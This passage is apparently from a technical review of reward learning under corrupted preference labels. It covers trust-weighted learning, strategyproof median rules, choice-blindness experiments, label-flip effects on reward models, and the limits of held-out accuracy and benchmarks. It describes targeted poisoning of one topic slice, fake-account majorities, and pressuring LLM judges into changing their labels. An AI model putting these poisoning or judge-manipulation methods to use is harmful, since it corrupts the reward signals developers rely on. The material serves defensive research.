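Hosseini and colleagues prove that the comparisons leave only the sign and a harmless constant undetermined if they connect all the outputs and the raters have enough pairs in common. Their experiments don't meet this condition, because each rater labels a separate set of pairs. If four raters had no outputs in common and the reward function could take any form, it could be right on one rater's outputs and reversed on another's, so $2^4 = 16$ combinations of signs would fit equally well. Using one neural network for all the outputs makes many of these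 combinations hard to represent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Giving raters some shared pairs would be an easy precaution.

### The reliable-majority condition

TTP's starting point determines which of the two explanations it reaches. The reward starts at zero everywhere and all raters start with the same positive trust, so the first update is close to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Honest and hostile raters push the reward in opposite directions, so it moves in the direction favored by the larger group. With two honest raters and one hostile rater, an ordinary fit would put A ahead by 0.31, which is the right direction but too small a gap. The trust values then separate and reinforce that direction. With one honest rater and two hostile ones, the fit would put B ahead by 0.31, and the same process would reinforce the reversed reward.

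The method therefore needs reliable raters to outnumber hostile ones, which Hosseini and colleagues call the reliable-majority condition. Raters who answer at random don't count for either side, so in a group of ten, three reliable raters could outweigh two hostile ones if the other five were guessing.

Nobody can verify this condition from the comparisons. A panel of seven honest and three hostile raters when the true reward is $R$ produces every possible set of labels with the same probability as a panel of three honest and seven hostile raters when the true reward is $-R$. Any statistic computed from the labels, including agreement rates and learned trust values, therefore has the same distribution for both panels. More comparisons would make the seven-to-three split clearer without showing which side is honest.

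An attacker can also create a majority by using several accounts, since one person with six accounts looks like six raters who agree. In the synthetic tests each rater labelled the same number of pairs, but on a real platform a few hostile accounts could submit most of the labels and dominate the early updates even if honest raters outnumbered them.

A few trusted labels would settle the sign of the reward, because an honest judge would make opposite choices under the two explanations. On pairs whose true rewards differ by 1, the majority of 11 independent honest judgements would match the intended reward about 95% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues leave external anchors such as trusted labels to future work.

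### Results when the experimenter knows the reward

Hosseini and colleagues first tested TTP on invented sequences of behaviour with a known reward. Four simulated raters each labelled 256 pairs, and a run counted as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one. They compared the zero start with one in which the reward function began with large random values.

| Raters | Correct with zero start | Correct with large random start |
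|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

Each figure comes from 200 runs. The researchers then tried all 66 ways of dividing ten raters into reliable, random and hostile ones. When reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones, the zero start found the correct orientation in about 99% of runs on average, compared with about 57% for the large random start. With equal numbers it did about as well as chance, and with a hostile majority it learned the reversed reward. The start doesn't have to be exactly zero. With initial reward differences about the size an ordinary neural network would produce, at least 92% of runs were still correct in each reliable-majority mixture tested.

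The hostile raters in these tests were consistent. When the researchers reduced the strength of the one hostile rater among four to a half or a quarter, that rater's trust value moved closer to zero but stayed negative. They also simulated a rater who switched at random between honest and hostile answers. The trust value settled near zero when the rater was hostile half the time and became slightly positive when the rater was hostile a quarter of the time. TTP found the correct orientation in all of these runs.

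A rater who reverses every label ends up helping the learner, so an attacker who knows the method would answer honestly on most pairs and lie only on a chosen subject, such as one company's products. TTP gives each rater a single trust value, which the honest answers would keep positive, so the false labels would count as genuine evidence. If no other rater covers that subject, a reliable majority overall provides little protection there. Hosseini and colleagues mention trust that varies with context as future work, but they don't test this kind of attack.

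They also trained policies on four simulated control tasks. TTP ran on top of PEBBLE, an earlier method that asks for comparisons during training and gives all of them equal weight. They compared it with plain PEBBLE and with two methods for handling bad labels, RIME and MCP, as well as with a policy trained directly on the true reward. On three of the tasks, one of the four raters was hostile:

- On Sweep-Into, where a robot arm pushes an object into a hole, TTP reached a success rate of about 85%, and training on the true reward reached 100%. RIME stopped at roughly half of TTP's rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero.
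- On Cheetah-Run, a running task, TTP earned a return of about 800. The best of the other preference-based methods, RIME, earned at most 570.
- On Door-Open, TTP kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

Replacing the hostile rater with a random one narrowed the gaps on Sweep-Into and Cheetah-Run. This is expected because RIME and MCP are designed to find individual bad labels and don't reverse a rater's preferences.

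Experiments on the fourth task, Walker-Walk, compared different mixtures of five raters. With 500 comparisons, two reliable raters, two random ones and one hostile one produced a return of 533, but replacing the hostile rater with a third random one reduced it to 263. A hostile rater was more useful than a random one in three of the four pairs of mixtures that differed in this way, though the advantage had mostly disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. In the mixture with one hostile rater, full TTP eventually reached a return of about 950. Without the reduced weight for low-trust raters, it levelled off at about 550, and a variant that learned each rater's probability of reversing a label reached about 850. The paper's introduction claims better results than PEBBLE, RIME and MCP on four tasks, but the paper presents that comparison for only three.

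All of these checks used a known reward. Outside a simulation, an evaluator would see only the learned reward and the trust values. The evaluator could not rely on clear separation between the trust values, because they also separated in the reversed runs, with positive values for the hostile raters and negative values for the honest ones.

### Preferences and mistakes

The sign ambiguity is one case of a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) asks what an observer could infer about a person's reward function from knowing exactly what they would do in every situation. It models the person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. The observer knows only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

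Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result that, whatever policy a machine follows under this uncertainty, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

One might object that a planner that ignores its reward is a contrived explanation, and that the observer should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. They define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, which gives

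$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The hypothesis that a rater wants $R$ and pursues it fairly well predicts the same behaviour as the hypothesis that the rater wants the opposite of $R$ and pursues it backwards. Written as programs, the two differ by little more than two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can't separate them. In TTP, a negative trust value corresponds to the reversed planner. Adding raters doesn't help, because the learner can treat all of them as reversed at once.

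Other unwanted explanations are among the simplest. One assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else, so every action counts as a success. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an explanation people would accept is much longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

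This part of the argument is a conjecture with informal support. The formal results also depend on measuring program length in a reasonable programming language, since for any explanation, someone could design a language that makes it the shortest.

Honest raters create the same difficulty. Suppose that, between two equally accurate answers, raters pick the more confident one 60% of the time. They may value confidence, with a reward of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, or they may not value it and have a bias that shifts their choices by the same amount. Both explanations predict 60% on new pairs. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that such a tie between theories in physics doesn't matter in practice, because both make the same predictions. But a developer uses a reward function to choose the model's behaviour, and the two explanations lead to different choices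 about whether it should sound more confident.

Learners avoid the problem by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want, or how rationally they act, that can't be derived from observation. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that people make random mistakes but are more likely to pick what they really prefer. This rules out the reversed reward, but it also treats every systematic bias as a preference. The reliable-majority condition is weaker in one respect, because it allows some raters to be consistently wrong. Using trusted labels means assuming that certain judges, under certain conditions, reveal what they want.

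Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about when somebody else is acting irrationally, and a learner could build in some of the assumptions behind those judgements. They also describe early work on a model of human planning that starts out as noisily rational and then adapts to systematic errors. TTP starts similarly, with equal positive trust in everyone. How much an evaluator has to assume depends on the question. Choosing between $R$ and $-R$ takes only one correct yes-or-no answer, but separating preferences from biases feature by feature takes many more.

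### Raters who lie for their own benefit

TTP also assumes that everyone shares one reward function. Suppose three raters like formal answers and a fourth sincerely likes casual ones. TTP could give the fourth rater a negative trust value and count each of their votes for a casual answer as evidence for formal ones. This would be a mistake, but it would be the right way to treat a saboteur, who could give the same labels.

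Kleine Buening and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that each rater has a legitimate reward function of their own. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ according to rater $i$'s true preferences. The quantity to maximise is the group's average welfare:

$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\pi).$$

Strategyproofness then requires that, whatever the other raters report,

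$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big].$$

Here $D_i^*$ is the rater's honest data, $\tilde D_i$ is the false data, and $D_{-i}$ is everyone else's data. An approximately strategyproof learner allows a gain of at most a small amount $\varepsilon$.

An example from their proofs shows how lying can benefit a rater. Suppose rater 1 cares only about accuracy and rater 2 only about friendliness (the names of the qualities are ours). Policy A scores 0.5 on both, while policy B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If both raters answer honestly, a learner that maximises average reward picks A, which averages 0.5 compared with 0.375 for B. Now suppose rater 1 also pretends to dislike friendliness as much as rater 2 likes it. Friendliness cancels out of the average, A's apparent score falls to 0.25, below B's 0.375,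 and the learner picks B. Rater 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0, and the true average falls by a quarter. The false labels fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, so they look like those of an ordinary person who dislikes friendly answers.

Paying raters for honesty can discourage such lies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses strategyproof learning alongside peer prediction, which pays raters for informative answers without needing an answer key. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical and change the learning rule instead.

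### Why strategyproofness costs performance

Strategyproofness makes it hard to reach compromises. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite policy, which that rater values at 1 and the other nine value at almost nothing. All ten value a compromise policy at 0.99. The compromise gives an average reward of 0.99, while any rater's favourite gives about 0.1.

Under the voting theorem behind the $1/k$ limit, the rule has little chance of choosing the compromise, even if it may use a lottery. Following one rater never produces the compromise, because it is nobody's favourite. Choosing between two options fixed in advance produces it only if it is one of the two, which it usually isn't when there are many possible compromises. With ten raters, the worst-case loss is therefore at least 90% of the best possible average, no matter how many comparisons they provide.

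The loss is much smaller in milder cases. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a random dictatorship, which follows one rater chosen by lottery. It is strategyproof, and when everyone has the same preferences, it chooses what they all want. In the earlier example with nine raters for A and one for B, a lottery with equal odds would pick A 90% of the time. Its expected loss would be 0.08 points per rater, a tenth of the loss from always following the tenth rater.

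Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary pooled RLHF approaches a random dictatorship if raters answer without randomness and each rater's share of the labels is the same for every question. If nine raters in ten always pick A, a model that reproduces the label frequencies picks A 90% of the time, as a random dictatorship would. A model that always returns its highest-scoring answer would instead pick A every time.

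Under another of their strategyproof rules, raters vote separately on each choice the system will face. Each rater can say only which option is better, so exaggerating has no effect. But these results assume that raters report their preferences directly, so they don't cover the errors that arise when a learner estimates preferences from noisy comparisons.

### The median rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues do include those errors. Their method describes each rater's reward as a set of weights on known features of the outputs, and it works as follows:

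1. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, together with a range of plausible values.
2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across raters.
3. It picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the plausible ranges.

Suppose one feature of an answer is its level of detail, which runs from −1 for terse to 1 for detailed, and three raters give it true weights of 0.2, 0.3 and −0.3. A learner that averages the weights gets about 0.07 and writes detailed answers. If the third rater answers as though the weight were −0.9, the average becomes −0.13 and the learner writes terse answers. To do this, the third rater only has to pick the terser of two answers that differ by one unit of detail 71% of the time instead of 57%. The median is 0.2 with or without the lie, so the third rater would gain nothing by lying to a learner that uses the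 median.

The median rule lowers the group's average if the third rater's true weight is −0.9. Terse answers would then give an average of 0.13, but the rule still selects detailed ones, which give −0.13. The third rater's labels are the same whether the weight is truly −0.9 or exaggerated from −0.3, so a rule that is unaffected by the exaggeration must also be unaffected by a true preference of that strength.

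The method avoids the $1/k$ limit by making the strong assumption that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The assumption fails for the two policies above, where more accuracy meant giving up all the friendliness. It could easily fail for text too, since extra detail tends to make an answer longer.

Under this assumption, the most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, provided that each rater's pairs cover the full range of possible policies. The bound on lost welfare is roughly

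$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a coverage factor. The terms are equal when $n = k^3$. With 10 raters this means 1,000 comparisons from each, and with 40, the size of the InstructGPT team, it means 64,000 from each. These are upper bounds, so the method may need far fewer comparisons in practice, but the paper contains no experiments that would show this.

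The first term also needs a condition that the theorem doesn't state. The proof assumes that the median of the raters' weights approaches their mean as the number of raters grows, which is true for symmetric distributions but not in general. In a population with equal numbers of people whose weights are −0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, the median stays at 0.2 and the mean at −0.13 however many raters take part, so the loss stays at about 0.27 points per person.

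Medians resist hostile raters only when the honest raters mostly agree. If seven honest raters split four to three in favour of more detail, two hostile raters can reverse the result by joining the smaller side, even though the honest raters outnumber them seven to two.

### Whose welfare counts

If its assumptions hold, a strategyproof learner, unlike TTP, gives an evaluator a bound on the loss in welfare in advance, without an answer key, and raters have little reason to lie. But the theorem bounds only the loss in the $k$ raters' welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues explicitly assume that these raters represent the population whose preferences the developer wants to serve, and the guarantee can replace a measurement of regret only if they do.

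Suppose 60% of a product's users want detailed answers, but six of the nine raters on the panel want terse ones. Even if every rater answers honestly, the median rule will choose terse answers. An attacker who controls recruitment therefore doesn't need false labels, because they can select people who already hold the views they want to promote. Saboteurs on the panel who really prefer harmful outputs don't have to lie either, because under the theorem their preference is part of the welfare to be maximised. To rule out either kind of manipulation, the evaluator needs to know who the raters are and how the platform recruited them, which the comparisons don't show.

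## Held-out accuracy when the labels are corrupted

The usual way to check a reward model is to measure its pairwise accuracy on labelled pairs held out from training. However, the held-out labels come from the same raters and platform as the training labels, so whatever corrupted one set may have corrupted the other.

Random errors in the held-out labels are fairly harmless. Suppose a reward model ranks a share $a$ of pairs correctly, and a share $q$ of the test labels are reversed at random. Its measured accuracy is

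$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q = q + (1-2q)\,a.$$

If 10% of the labels are reversed at random, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better model still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. An attacker who chooses which labels to reverse can make the worse model score higher.

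### Swapped choices that raters did not notice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their answers. Wu adapted the experiment from research on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice when the option they chose is swapped for one they rejected. In the original experiments, people chose between faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

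Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, a website where researchers find study participants. Each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons released by Anthropic. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants the answer they had selected on a new page and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per participant, Wu showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval: 86% to 94%). The 18 objections came from 11 people, so the other 39 missed every swap.

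One participant picked an answer about why people associate the planet Venus with Lucifer. The page then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Most of the undetected swaps were less striking. Language models that coded all 200 written justifications traced 21% to the substituted answer and 34.5% to the answer the participant had really chosen, and found 35.5% too vague to trace. The participants whose reasons fitted their original choice still did not object to the swap. Wu argues that this makes no difference to a developer, because a rater who notices a false label and stays silent leaves it in the data.

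The swaps happened after the participants had chosen, so they would not have changed the labels that an ordinary platform records. The experiment is better evidence about a possible safeguard, showing raters their recorded choices and asking them to confirm. If a platform had altered the labels, this safeguard would have caught few of the changes. Software errors can have the same effect as tampering. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that affected which answer counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples. People found it by manual inspection months after the release.

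The 91% figure might not apply to professional raters. Wu's sample was small, and many professional platforms keep both answers on screen, which could make a swap easier to notice. Ordinary labelling also doesn't require a written justification, and nobody knows whether writing one makes people more or less likely to object.

Language models that replace human raters have a different weakness. Wu calmly told fifteen LLM judges that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six 4% to 33% of the time. The paper's abstract says that acceptance rises to over 50% when the judge's earlier reasoning is missing from the conversation, but that figure is for one model, DeepSeek-R1. The increase was significant in four of the fifteen models, and six still caught nearly every swap. Social pressure was much more effective. When the experimenter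 correctly named the judge's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. An attacker who can insert text into a judge's conversation may therefore be able to change its labels without misstating its original choice.

### Accuracy and margin under random swaps

Wu's dose-response experiment measured how false labels affect a reward model. Wu reversed the labels on a randomly chosen 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) on the resulting data. Wu tested all the models on the same 8,552 pairs, measuring pairwise accuracy and the average reward margin, which is the difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer.

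DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the training labels were false. It fell by 2.5 points at 20%, by 4.5 at 30% and by 17.4 at 50%, where the labels contain no information and accuracy drops to chance. The margin shrank much faster. According to fitted curves, DeBERTa's margin halved at 16.3% false labels and Gemma's at 32.6%.

Much of this difference arises because, as noted earlier, random flips shrink the fitted reward difference without changing the ranking. If honest raters prefer an answer with probability $p$ and a share $q$ of labels are reversed at random, the best-fitting reward difference becomes

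$$\log\frac{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}{1 - p(1-q) - (1-p)q}.$$

For a 73% preference, reversing a quarter of the labels cuts the margin from 1 to 0.47. For a 95% preference, reversing 15% cuts it from 2.94 to 1.48. The margin halves when roughly 15% to 25% of the labels are reversed. An exact fit to the label frequencies could not produce Gemma's figure of 32.6%, so something else must also matter.

A smaller margin is not necessarily a problem. If every reward is half as large, best-of-N still picks the same answers. In reinforcement learning, halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty, so the policy moves less but in the same direction.

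Changes in the ranking of test pairs are better evidence of damage than accuracy, because new errors and new correct answers offset each other in the accuracy figure. With 10% of the training labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between training runs, but the share of pairs ranked differently grew to 20.4% with 30% of the labels reversed and 43.7% with half reversed.

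The models trained on corrupted labels also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels and 0.29 for the one trained with 30% of the labels reversed. With 50% reversed, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.39. That model had no preferences to learn and partly ranked answers by length, so a policy trained on its scores would probably become wordier.

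Noise in the test set makes the damage look smaller than it is. Wu cites the original 2022 paper on HH-RLHF for an agreement rate of about 63% between researchers and raters, and the Prolific participants agreed with the dataset's labels 56.1% of the time. Wu infers that 10–15% of the original labels are noise, but the true share could be higher. If researchers and raters each depart from a shared correct answer at the same rate $e$, independently of each other, then

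$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.63 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e \approx 0.245.$$

Some of those departures are differences in taste, but they affect measured accuracy just as errors do. With 24.5% of the test labels reversed, a perfect learner would score 75.5%, and any change in real accuracy would look about half as large. The measured drop of 0.9 points would then correspond to a real drop of about 1.8 points.

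*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar insensitivity on RewardBench, a public accuracy benchmark. Under a type of label noise it calls shift noise, average accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% at every noise level, compared with 84.3% without noise. Random labels reduced accuracy more, to 53.2% when every label was random. Scores on safety questions held up well in all the other conditions. But a reward model can tolerate a lot of random noise on a subject and still be easy to manipulate on one answer, as in Wu, Wang and colleagues' preference-poisoning attack on safety comparisons.

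### Targeted swaps and best-of-N

Wu also compared two ways of choosing which 30% of the training labels to reverse. Reversing the pairs with the highest margins left most of the signal intact. Reversing the pairs with the lowest margins, where the two answers were hardest to tell apart, nearly destroyed it for both architectures. After the low-margin reversal, DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random. After the high-margin reversal, it ranked 23% differently.

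This is surprising, because a false label on a clear choice contradicts the true reward more strongly than a false label on a close one. In the robot experiments on R3M, flipping the clearest 25% of comparisons removed most of the achievable return. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the R3M experiments used a known true reward to sort the pairs. Wu's paper doesn't explain how the margins used for sorting were calculated, which also makes it hard to judge whether a real attacker could find the same pairs.

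Honest mistakes may follow the more damaging pattern. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that some public preference datasets have close to 50% noise, and that disagreement is highest on complex or ambiguous prompts. Wu argues that choice blindness also occurs mostly when preferences are weak. The evidence comes from the LLM judges, though, and the experiment counted a judge's preference as strong if it matched the human label, which is a rough measure.

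In the best-of-N test, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. For each DeBERTa or Gemma proxy, Wu then selected the answer it scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64.

The gold model was a reward model trained on the original labels. Its scores for the selected answers rose by up to 0.335 when the proxy was also trained on clean labels, but did not rise at all when half of the proxy's training labels were false. Yet every proxy's own scores kept rising with N.

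In best-of-N sampling, a rising proxy score is not evidence of improvement, because the highest of 64 scores is never lower than the highest of the first 32. Even if the scores were pure noise, the best of 64 would on average be more than two standard deviations above the mean. A developer who watches only the proxy score would therefore appear to see progress however corrupted the labels were.

The result is weaker evidence against held-out accuracy because the complete failure occurred when half the labels were reversed. Accuracy had also dropped to chance at that level, so measuring it would have revealed the problem. The gains also shrank at lower levels of corruption, where accuracy barely changed, but Wu gives numbers only for the two extremes. The gold model was trained on the same dataset as the proxies, so it shares any mistakes in the original labels. Wu did not run reinforcement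 learning, and both reward models are small compared with those in production systems, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more.

### Why better statistics need a clean reference

Statistical tests can detect corruption that a drop in accuracy would not reveal. McNemar's test compares two models on the same test pairs, using only the pairs that exactly one of them ranks correctly. If the models were equally accurate, each would be right on about half of those pairs. When DeBERTa trained with 10% of the labels reversed was compared with DeBERTa trained on clean labels, exactly one model was right on about 966 of the 8,552 test pairs, and the clean model was right on about 77 more of these than the corrupted one. If the two were equally accurate, a gap that large would arise by chance a little over 1% of the time.

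In Wu's experiment, this test detected the corruption in 64% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were false, and in all comparisons when 20% or more were false. A second test, which used five models at each level, detected every level of corruption. Wu calls the difference between these results and the small drop in accuracy a "detection gap".

Closing the gap with McNemar's test requires a model known to come from clean labels, which developers rarely have. Training five models on one corrupted dataset doesn't help, because all five will be corrupted. A developer could compare a new reward model with last year's, but any difference might come from new raters, prompts or instructions. A low average margin is similarly hard to interpret without a clean model, because it could mean that many labels are false, or that the answers were close in quality and honest raters disagreed. Both tests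 also rely on the held-out labels to decide which of the two models is better.

### When the test set shares the attack

Suppose 5% of the pairs in a dataset concern one company's products, and an attacker has reversed the label on every one of those pairs. The developer splits the dataset at random, so the reversed pairs make up about 5% of both the training set and the test set. One learner recovers the true preferences on all pairs despite the attack, while another learns to predict the labels exactly as given, including the reversed ones.

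| Learner | Accuracy on held-out labels | Accuracy on true preferences | Accuracy on true preferences in the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the true preferences | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Learns the attack | 100% | 95% | 0% |

Held-out accuracy ranks the two learners in the wrong order, and McNemar's test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong learner. On a test set the size of HH-RLHF's, the learners would disagree on about 428 pairs, and the one that learned the attack would be scored correct on all of them.

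The attacker needs to corrupt only a majority of the labels in the slice. If the slice is a share $s$ of the data and a share $f$ of the slice's labels are false, a learner of the true preferences scores $1 - sf$. A learner that reverses the preferences on the slice scores $1 - s(1-f)$, which is higher whenever $f$ is above one half. With $s = 5\%$ and $f = 60\%$, the scores are 97% and 98%, and the attacker has changed only 3% of all labels.

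Perfect scores like these would look suspicious, but ordinary disagreement among labelers keeps scores well below 100%. If honest labels match the true preference 75.5% of the time and the attacker reverses the whole slice, a model that learns the true preferences scores about 73%, while one that learns the attack scores 75.5%. A developer would probably mistake the higher score for a modest improvement.

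The error also affects defences tuned on held-out data. A developer who chooses R3M's penalty $\lambda$ by held-out accuracy will pick a value that lets the attack through over one that resists it. Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times, gives the same result because every part of the dataset contains the attack.

Splitting the data by rater instead of by pair can help if the attacker controls only a few accounts and honest raters have also labelled the slice, but not if a platform alters everyone's labels. Testing on labels that the attacker could not reach is the more general remedy, although finding an unknown slice may take a large sample.

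### Benchmarks with labels from elsewhere

Public benchmarks have such labels, at least when the attacker has access only to the developer's own data. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For each ordinary prompt, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. What counts as correct depends on the domain:

- For factual questions, two language models have to agree on whether an answer is accurate.
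- For precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, a program checks whether the answer complies.
- For maths, the researchers took a majority vote among generated answers and then checked every item by hand.
- For safety, they used written rubrics with GPT-4o as a judge and again checked every item.
- For staying on topic, they generated the wrong answers from slightly altered prompts, so the labels follow from how they made the answers.

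A sixth domain contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. In this domain, the reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

To check whether the benchmark predicts useful performance, the researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests, in areas such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between benchmark score and average performance was 0.87. The answers were judged mostly against the tests' own answer keys, so the result is good evidence about correctness but little evidence about matters of taste.

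The link to reinforcement learning was weaker. The researchers trained policies with 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a comparable model trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the level of the DPO model. When the reward model had started from a different base model than the policy, even top-scoring ones often failed to improve the policy. Performance also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the ones used in PPO.

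A high correlation across 113 models also doesn't mean the benchmark would reveal an attack. Suppose one real question in 1,000 concerns the company in the example above. A benchmark of this size would contain about two such questions, and a model that got both wrong would lose roughly a tenth of a point. Because the benchmark is public, an attacker could also choose a subject it doesn't cover.

Other benchmarks are meant to measure preferences that differ from person to person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses written criteria for what a particular user wants from an answer.

 

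A language model wrote a preferred answer to meet the personal criteria and a rejected answer to avoid them. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for accuracy and relevance, but on the personal criteria the preferred answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The best reward model reached 75.94% accuracy in its strongest subject area.

Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts best-of-N and PPO results better than earlier personalised benchmarks do. But they used the same personal criteria in the benchmark and to judge the policies, which may explain part of the improvement. The criteria came from an existing dataset, and someone who corrupted them would corrupt both the benchmark and the test of its usefulness.

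### Equal accuracy and unequal policies

Even perfectly clean test labels leave the question of how well accuracy predicts the resulting policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied this with ten reward models, which they made by randomly flipping different shares of the same training labels. Each model took a turn as the truth while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they compared a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy with a policy $\pi^*$ optimised directly for the model that stood in for the truth:

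$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average score from the stand-in for the truth, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. A value of 1 means the proxy did as well as the stand-in, and 0 means it brought no improvement over $\pi_0$.

More accurate proxies generally led to better policies. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results. Wen and colleagues also ranked the nine policies and scored the one from the most accurate proxy, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, while picking a proxy at random would give about 0.31. Choosing by accuracy is much better than choosing at random, but it often misses the best reward model. These proxies differed only through random label flips, so the experiment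 doesn't measure how well accuracy would predict policy quality after a targeted attack.

Two reward models with nearly identical accuracy can have opposite effects on a policy's performance. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, including 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but average performance on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

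The difference may lie in the judges' reasons. In one example, a user describes a presentation that went badly, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations used as ground truth and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against human annotators, but any blind spot in Gemini 3 Pro would affect both the references and the scores.

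Answer length can cause a similar failure. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better chat performance. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write longer answers, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

One reason for these failures is that the new policy may write answers that were rare or absent in the original pairs, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that during training, the reward model scores only the policy's own outputs on the training prompts. Accuracy on a general benchmark may therefore be misleading.

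*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four language models and 13 reward models. It treated another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, and used it both to label the pairs and to score the trained policies. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted the improvement markedly better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, but the correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative.

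Wen and colleagues' findings suggest that how closely the test prompts match the policy's training prompts matters more than where the answers come from. Drawing the test answers from the policy's starting model did not consistently improve their predictions, but replacing more of the test prompts with paraphrases steadily weakened the prediction for PPO. This favours testing on the prompts that the policy will train on. However, labels for those prompts are likely to come from the developer's usual raters, whom an attacker may already have reached. A public benchmark has independent labels but less relevant prompts.

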